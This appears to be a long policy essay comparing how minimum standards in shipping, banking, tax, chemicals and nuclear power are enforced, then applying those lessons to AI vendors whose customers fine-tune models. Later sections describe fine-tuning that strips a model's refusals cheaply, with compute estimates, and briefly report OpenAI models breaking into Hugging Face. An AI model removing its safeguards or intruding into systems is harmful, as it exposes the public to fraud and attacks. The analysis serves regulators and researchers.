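The United States never adopted the global rules. It has its own minimum tax on American companies' foreign profits, and it objected to other countries collecting top-up taxes from those companies. In 2025 Congress considered extra taxes on investors from countries whose taxes on American companies it regarded as unfair. That June the other members of the G7, a group of large rich economies, agreed in principle to exempt American multinationals, and Congress dropped the proposal.

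In January 2026 more than 140 countries agreed to the details. From that year, countries that apply the exemption can't collect a top-up from a group with an American parent under the second or third step above. The haven can still collect its own top-up, so American groups continue to pay 15% in places such as Bermuda that tax them directly.

The American tax is looser because it pools foreign profits from all countries. A company that pays 30% on half of its foreign profits and nothing on the other half has an average rate of 15%, which can be enough to avoid further tax. Under the global rules, it would owe a top-up on the untaxed half. A haven that wants to attract American groups therefore has less reason to collect a top-up, because no other country will take the money if it doesn't. But a haven that dropped its top-up would lose revenue from German groups, so most havens may keep it.

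The exemption also weakens political support for the minimum tax. A German company that competes with an American one can now complain that its own government taxes it more harshly. A threat in 2025 to tax investors in the American market led to the exemption, whereas access to that market had helped establish the Basel capital minimum in 1987.

### Two industries that policed themselves

Companies can also agree on minimum standards without a government. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Four years later, the American chemical manufacturers' association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and dealing with neighbours. In the programme's early years, the association relied on members to report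 their own progress and had no real penalty for those that did little.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000), using official records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. They compared each company's emissions with what was normal for plants of its size and type. Members started out dirtier than average and improved no faster than non-members. Some results suggested that they improved more slowly. A company could use the Responsible Care name to reassure the public whether or not it had done what the programme required.

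Later research is more mixed. In two studies from 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that members' plants released about 16% more air pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants outside the programme. They also estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. An explosion harms the company's own plant and workers, while routine emissions mostly affect the neighbours, so even a programme without penalties may help companies do what is already in their interest.

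#### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The sociologist Joseph Rees described it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO. Teams that include staff from other operators visit each plant roughly every two years and grade it. INPO does not publish the grades but announces them to the assembled chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others.

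The operators had good reason to care about one another's plants. Another serious accident anywhere in the country could have turned the public and the government against all of them. Federal law also requires every operator to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers. The operators jointly own an insurer too, so a fire at one plant could cost the rest money. That insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

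Peer pressure alone didn't always raise standards. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the federal regulator closed the plant after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a scathing report on the company's management, and the company's chief executive soon left. Rees argues that INPO could press its members so hard partly because the regulator backed it.

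Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common measure of how well operators run a reactor, fell from roughly seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, since the regulator tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and operators were learning from experience. But nuclear companies, unlike chemical companies, couldn't get the benefits of membership while ignoring the inspections.

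### When a floor holds

| Agreement | Who looks for cheating | What a cheat loses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Port inspection | Countries other than the flag state | Time in port, then access to members' ports | Large open registries perform almost as well as traditional ones, but the shadow fleet escapes |
| Basel | Each country's own supervisors | Possibly access to New York and London in 1987, very little since | Capital rose, but banks moved risk to where the rule didn't count it |
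| Minimum tax | Tax offices in several countries | Revenue, which another country collects | Havens adopted the 15% rate, but American groups won a partial exemption |
| Responsible Care, early years | Mainly the members themselves | Almost nothing | Members cut emissions no faster than others |
| Nuclear operators' institute | Other operators, with a regulator behind them | Standing, cheaper insurance and ultimately permission to run | Reactors ran much more reliably |

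The agreements that worked did so by controlling access to something the cheats needed. Better inspection makes a ban from a port more likely, but the ban does not deter a shipowner who never needs that port. Responsible Care failed for the same reason, since a company could sell chemicals just as well without a good record in the programme.

Access to check compliance has to go to someone who would be harmed by ignoring violations. A port inspector protects the port country's own coast, and Germany gains revenue when it collects a top-up tax that a tax haven has waived. A national bank supervisor who enforces Basel strictly may put local banks at a disadvantage, and so has a reason to be lenient. The nuclear operators managed to inspect one another because each would have suffered from the others' failures.

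The penalty also has to stay with the offender. A Paris ban still applies after a ship changes its flag or owner, and a top-up tax still applies when a group moves its profits to a tax haven. The original Basel rule applied to a loan only while it was on the bank's books, so a bank could move the loan off its books and avoid the capital charge while keeping most of the risk.

None of this protects a minimum standard from a country powerful enough to leave the agreement. Russia can register tankers that other registries reject, and the United States could threaten its partners' investors until those partners exempted US companies. The Paris members have coped better with Russia's departure than the tax agreement's members might cope with a complete US withdrawal, because the Paris members don't need Russia's help to inspect the ships that come to their ports.

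An AI vendor that keeps its weights on its own machines depends on data centres, business customers and usually a cloud company, much as a shipowner depends on a few large ports. A customer who has downloaded open weights depends much less on others, and a ban on the vendor wouldn't affect the copies already in use.

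## Rules and agreements that could hold AI vendors to a floor

None of the main AI laws in force in the European Union or the United States in December 2026 specifically requires a vendor to check whether a customer's fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals. A few rules come close, and contracts, cloud companies and insurers could fill part of the gap. Like port inspection, enforcing a floor for AI vendors would require someone to check for lost safeguards, a penalty larger than what a vendor gains by losing them, and control over something vendors can't do without.

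### Europe's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating point operations, or FLOP (single steps of arithmetic), and it can generate language, images or video. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes the model poses a systemic risk, and the provider must also deal with dangers such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

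A customer who tunes such a model can also become a provider, but only if the tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission asks whether the tuning took more than a third of the computing used for the original training. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning doesn't exceed that threshold.

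The bank would fall a very long way below it. Engineers usually estimate training compute as

compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens.

Suppose the bank picks a model with 70 billion weights that its vendor trained on 15 trillion tokens, and tunes it on 2,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each.

| | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
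| One third of that | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| The bank's tuning | 2 million | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ |

The bank would need 2.5 million times as much data to reach the threshold. If it can't find out or estimate how much compute the vendor used, it can use a third of 10²³ FLOP as the threshold instead for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk, as the law firm Freshfields explains. Even the lower figure is about 40,000 times the compute the bank uses.

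A start-up could cross the line by training a small model on another trillion tokens of program code. If the vendor had used 2 trillion tokens, the start-up would have used half the original compute, perhaps without weakening any refusals. But someone who removes the refusals from a much more capable model with 100 examples stays far below the line. Compute is a sensible measure of how much a customer has added to a model's abilities, but a poor guide to how much safety training the customer has undone.

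The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could decide that a change that used little compute had significantly raised a model's systemic risk, but it would first have to learn about the change. Even a customer who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification.

A vendor seems to keep its duties for a tuned model if its own staff do the tuning for the bank. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that any later training by the original provider, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle, including tuning for a specialised use. If the bank uploads the examples itself through a self-serve page, the bank is probably the modifier, and below the line it takes on no provider duties. On this reading, a vendor can reduce its responsibilities by selling customers the tools instead of tuning models for them.

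#### The Code of Practice

Providers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code, and xAI had signed only the safety chapter. PPC Land reported that Meta declined to sign. A provider that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements another way.

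The safety chapter comes closer than the Act to covering customer fine-tuning. Signatories promise safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, and the chapter gives fine-tuning attacks as an example. But an attack is deliberate, so it's unclear how much the promise covers a bank that accidentally weakens a model's refusals by fine-tuning it. The promise also applies only to models with systemic risk and to large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, so a vendor could keep it and still let customers fine-tune a model to stop refusing to write phishing emails.

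### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office asked additional questions of providers of models with systemic risk.

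The fines could deter a vendor that expects them to be enforced. In the two-vendor game, a vendor that loosened first gained $3 million a year. A €15 million fine would outweigh one year's gain if the vendor thought it had more than a one in five chance of paying it (treating a euro as a dollar). The chance is probably much lower for safeguards lost in tuning. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and nothing in the one-third rule directs them to examine a bank's private adapter.

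The AI Office will depend partly on tips, and has opened channels for public complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on another provider's model. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, says those companies can complain about a provider's documentation, copyright policy or cybersecurity. The bank is unlikely to complain about weakened refusals it never noticed, but an employee who knew that a vendor had stopped testing tuned models could report it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July.

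Some of the models that customers tune, including Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o, aren't fully subject to the EU AI Act yet, because providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

The EU has also amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for certain high-risk uses until December 2027. These include judging people's creditworthiness, so a bank that tunes a model for that purpose has another year before the rules apply.

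The AI Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content without the consent of the person shown, effective 2 December 2026. The ban depends on what the system generates, so it should cover a fine-tuned image model however little compute the tuning took. Lawmakers can write a rule like this when nobody has a legitimate use for the output, but a similar rule for questions about money laundering would be much harder to write because a bank's fraud team has to ask them.

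### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, roughly the risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties.

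Neither law covers the bank, because it has never trained a model on that scale. The laws may cover its vendor, but weakened refusals would matter under them only if they could contribute to a catastrophe.

SB 53 could still make a promise about tuning enforceable. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own published plan up to $1 million per violation, so a vendor that promised to test every tuned version of its best model would have to do so. But the law doesn't require that promise, and the risk of a fine gives a cautious vendor some reason not to make it. The maximum fine for one violation is also less than the $3 million gain in the two-vendor game.

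Congress may override these laws before anyone can judge how well they work. In late 2025, President Trump signed an order to curtail state AI laws, but states led by both parties kept legislating (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act.

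Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements as model documentation, risk plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. The duties depend on the developer's size, and none of those listed specifically covers customer fine-tuning. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

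The FRONTIER Act would pre-empt SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315 (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). Child safety laws and some others would survive. Federal law would then set a ceiling on state rules instead of a floor, as it did when Congress barred most states from setting their own car standards. A state might no longer be able to require vendors to test fine-tuned models for catastrophic risks, although it might still be able to act against ordinary fraud.

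### Lawsuits as a substitute for rules

States can also sue vendors under laws that are not specific to AI. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press reported that they accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times.

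These suits don't appear to involve customer tuning. But if the states win, every vendor would have reason to expect a higher L, the cost of weak safeguards in the two-vendor game. A state is also better placed to sue than someone who has lost money to a phishing email, because it can demand a vendor's internal records and look for a pattern across many victims.

A vendor would probably blame the customer who tuned the model. American courts often excuse a manufacturer if the buyer substantially altered the product, but they are less likely to do so if the manufacturer could have foreseen the change. A vendor that sells fine-tuning would struggle to argue that it didn't expect customers to alter the model.

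In the EU, a new product liability directive covers software that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer that authorises someone else's changes to a product may remain liable for them, so the directive may apply to tuning far below the one-third threshold. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but someone who loses only money to a phishing email would need to rely on another law.

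### Contracts, clouds, insurers and testers

A vendor's acceptable-use terms can cover customers and harms that the AI laws leave out. But the vendor has to enforce them against its own customers, and it loses revenue when it does.

Cloud companies have more power because a few of them host models from many vendors. Microsoft already withholds some tuned models that fail its safety tests. If every large cloud company did this, a lax vendor would struggle to reach business customers. But a cloud company loses little if it lets through a customer's model that helps defraud a stranger, whereas a country that inspects ships at its ports has more to lose from letting an unsafe one in. Cloud companies also earn money from usage and compete for the same customers.

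Insurers could reward careful vendors and customers with lower premiums, as the nuclear operators' insurer does. Some may exclude the risk instead. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that excludes these losses has no reason to inspect a model. One that covers them could ask for test results from after tuning, but it would care only about harm that its client might have to pay for.

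#### Testing after tuning

Outside testers can check directly whether a tuned model has stopped refusing harmful requests, but testing the original model before its release can't reveal damage that customers do later. Testing every tuned model would be expensive for a vendor with thousands of customers, but a random sample might be enough to check the vendor's own controls. If 1% of the vendor's tuned models had stopped refusing, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The tester could send harmful requests to each model without reading the customer's training data.

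Test results would be more reliable if the vendor didn't choose the tester. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would have let outside evaluators certify themselves. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicting that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". Factory auditors in Gujarat did much the same when factories chose and paid them.

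The Frontier Model Forum could in principle arrange inspections between AI vendors, as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations does between power companies. The Forum publishes technical guidance and helps its members share information about threats, but it doesn't appear to grade or punish members. Unlike the nuclear institute, it also has no regulator to back it up.

| Instrument | Who would find refusals lost in tuning? | What could a lax vendor lose? | What access does it control? |
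|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office, if it has reason to look | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, if the vendor breaches a duty | The EU market |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly the vendor | Up to $1 million per violation | None |
| State lawsuits | Investigators, usually after harm | Penalties and damages | Whatever a court orders |
| Cloud companies' rules | The cloud company | Its place on the platform | Computing and business customers |
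| Insurance | The insurer, if it covers AI losses | Affordable cover | Customers who insist on insurance |
| Frontier Model Forum | Probably nobody | Some standing among its peers | None |

### Why vendors can't simply agree to be strict

In the two-vendor game, both vendors would earn more if they agreed to keep strict defaults. Such agreements are suspect under American antitrust law because they stop rivals from offering something customers want.

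The National Society of Professional Engineers once had an ethics rule that barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competition on price would lead to cheap and dangerous work. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument, holding that competitors can't defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition is harmful. It called the attempt "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", the main American antitrust law. Anyone who wanted an exception had to ask Congress.

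Vendors that agreed never to let customers turn off a fraud filter would make a similar argument. Their agreement might save strangers from a good deal of fraud, but a court would ask how it affected competition for customers like the bank and might give the strangers' losses no weight.

Vendors can cooperate in less restrictive ways. They can share information about attacks, develop a common test or publish a standard that each company is free to ignore, although such a standard isn't really a floor. They can also lobby together for a law, because courts generally protect joint appeals to government.

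An antitrust exemption for agreements on AI safeguards could follow existing American law. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement between companies and give them a defence against antitrust suits, as it did in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers less protection. A standards body that registers under it can still lose a case, but pays ordinary damages instead of triple damages. Any exemption for AI vendors would need to name the safeguards it covers and exclude prices, since rivals meeting to discuss safeguards could also discuss prices.

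### The proposals of November and December 2026

On 30 November 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI separately asked for common limits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a five-part law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and controls on the overall pace of development. Parekh adds that government agencies or licensed testers would check models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government could block a training run as well as a release. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a floor that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from liability.

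Amodei calls the race to the bottom "very real" but thinks a company can also lead its rivals to improve. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says a similar effect occurs among customers only "sometimes". Researchers who care about safety may therefore put more pressure on vendors than careful customers do, although Amodei has an interest in describing Anthropic's influence favourably.

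OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. So far, then, the proposal has none of the features that made port inspection work.

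#### What the proposals would do about tuning

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, an idea that its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had put forward a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. For a passage of n tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n),

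where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, and a lower figure means better prediction. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

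Perplexity would be an especially poor measure of lost refusals. A tuned model can become much more willing to answer harmful requests while predicting ordinary text about as well as before. Similarly, the medical model kept its exam score while its refusals fell. A limit based on perplexity could therefore slow the development of more capable models but would do almost nothing about customer tuning.

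Amodei's evaluators could do more, because they would have access like that of employees and would check that safety practices work as described. They might notice changes that published settings don't show, such as a smaller monitoring team or an end to tests of tuned models. But the proposed tests cover the most capable models and the most serious risks. An evaluator testing whether a model helps with biological weapons might never examine the filter against ordinary fraud, or the small, older models that some vendors let customers tune. Parekh compares the evaluators to bank examiners, who are more dependable when the bank can't choose them.

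#### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was seeking rules to protect it from competition. This is a reasonable concern because compliance costs often take up a larger share of revenue at small companies. A $20 million evaluation programme would cost 0.1% of annual revenue at a vendor that earns $20 billion a year, but 20% at one that earns $100 million.

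Lawmakers can reduce this burden by exempting small developers or giving them lighter duties, as the FRONTIER Act would. But newcomers could then be laxer, which is how they win customers in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, so no threshold completely avoids both problems.

Some critics agree that competition endangers the public but don't trust the companies to write the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) accepted Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) also argued for regulation but against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

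Anthropic's leaked draft gave these critics some evidence. It would have let evaluators certify themselves, pre-empted state laws, and required the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before blocking a dangerous model. Hashim attributes this to Anthropic wanting protection from the government after its dispute with the Trump administration. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He also promised to revise the wording on state laws.

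Amodei's November outline addresses part of the criticism, since it leaves states free to pass stricter rules and keeps companies open to lawsuits. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators before any law requires it, and OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September even though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. These steps suggest that the two companies want more than protection from newcomers, but they don't show that either would support a rule against something profitable, such as letting large customers relax filters.

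Congress is unlikely to set a floor for AI vendors quickly. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and Senate Democrats are preparing a broad AI bill, but President Trump could veto it.

### Weights from vendors outside the agreement

A fraudster can download an open-weight model from a vendor that has joined no agreement, then fine-tune it to stop refusing harmful requests. If those models are good enough, a floor on other vendors might protect nobody and send customers to the least careful supplier. A downloaded model needs only a computer to run, so it is harder to restrict than the shadow-fleet tankers that avoid strict ports but must still dock somewhere.

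Hosting sites and cloud companies have limited control over open models. A site such as Hugging Face can only stop new downloads. A cloud company can refuse to run a model for a customer, which matters more for large models because most people would have to rent the hardware. At four bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up about 500 gigabytes, so running it takes at least seven data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop.

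Chip export controls work even less well against tuning. They can slow a foreign vendor training its next large model, but tuning an existing one takes very little computing. By the earlier formula, tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 1,600 examples of 200 tokens each takes about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. A modern data-centre chip running at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second would need about 40 seconds.

Laws can apply to the vendor that releases the weights. The AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain duties, but the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk or vendors that charge for commercial use, according to PPC Land. The EU could therefore fine a vendor that released a powerful open model without dealing with its systemic risks. It would have much less power over a vendor with no business or assets in Europe.

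How much a floor can achieve when open-weight models are available depends partly on how far those models trail closed ones. As of December 2026, the best open models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed models. If only the newest closed models can find and exploit serious software flaws, for example, strict safeguards could give defenders those months to repair their systems. The safeguards would give defenders no extra time against phishing emails, because open models can already write them well.

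A floor would also protect people from accidents, even if open models caught up completely. A bank can unintentionally weaken its chatbot's refusals by tuning on harmless examples. Such a bank isn't trying to evade the rules, and it will probably keep buying from established vendors because it wants support, insurance and someone to hold responsible. If its vendor has to test the tuned model, the bank will learn about the weakened refusals before its customers do.

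Strict rules for vendors could still push some honest customers towards open-weight models, where no vendor tests anything. Regulators could reduce that risk by putting duties on customers too. A bank supervisor, for example, could require a bank to test any tuned model before letting the public use it, whether the bank rented the model from Microsoft or downloaded it. Laufer and colleagues showed that a weak floor on customers alone can backfire, so this duty would work better alongside one on vendors.
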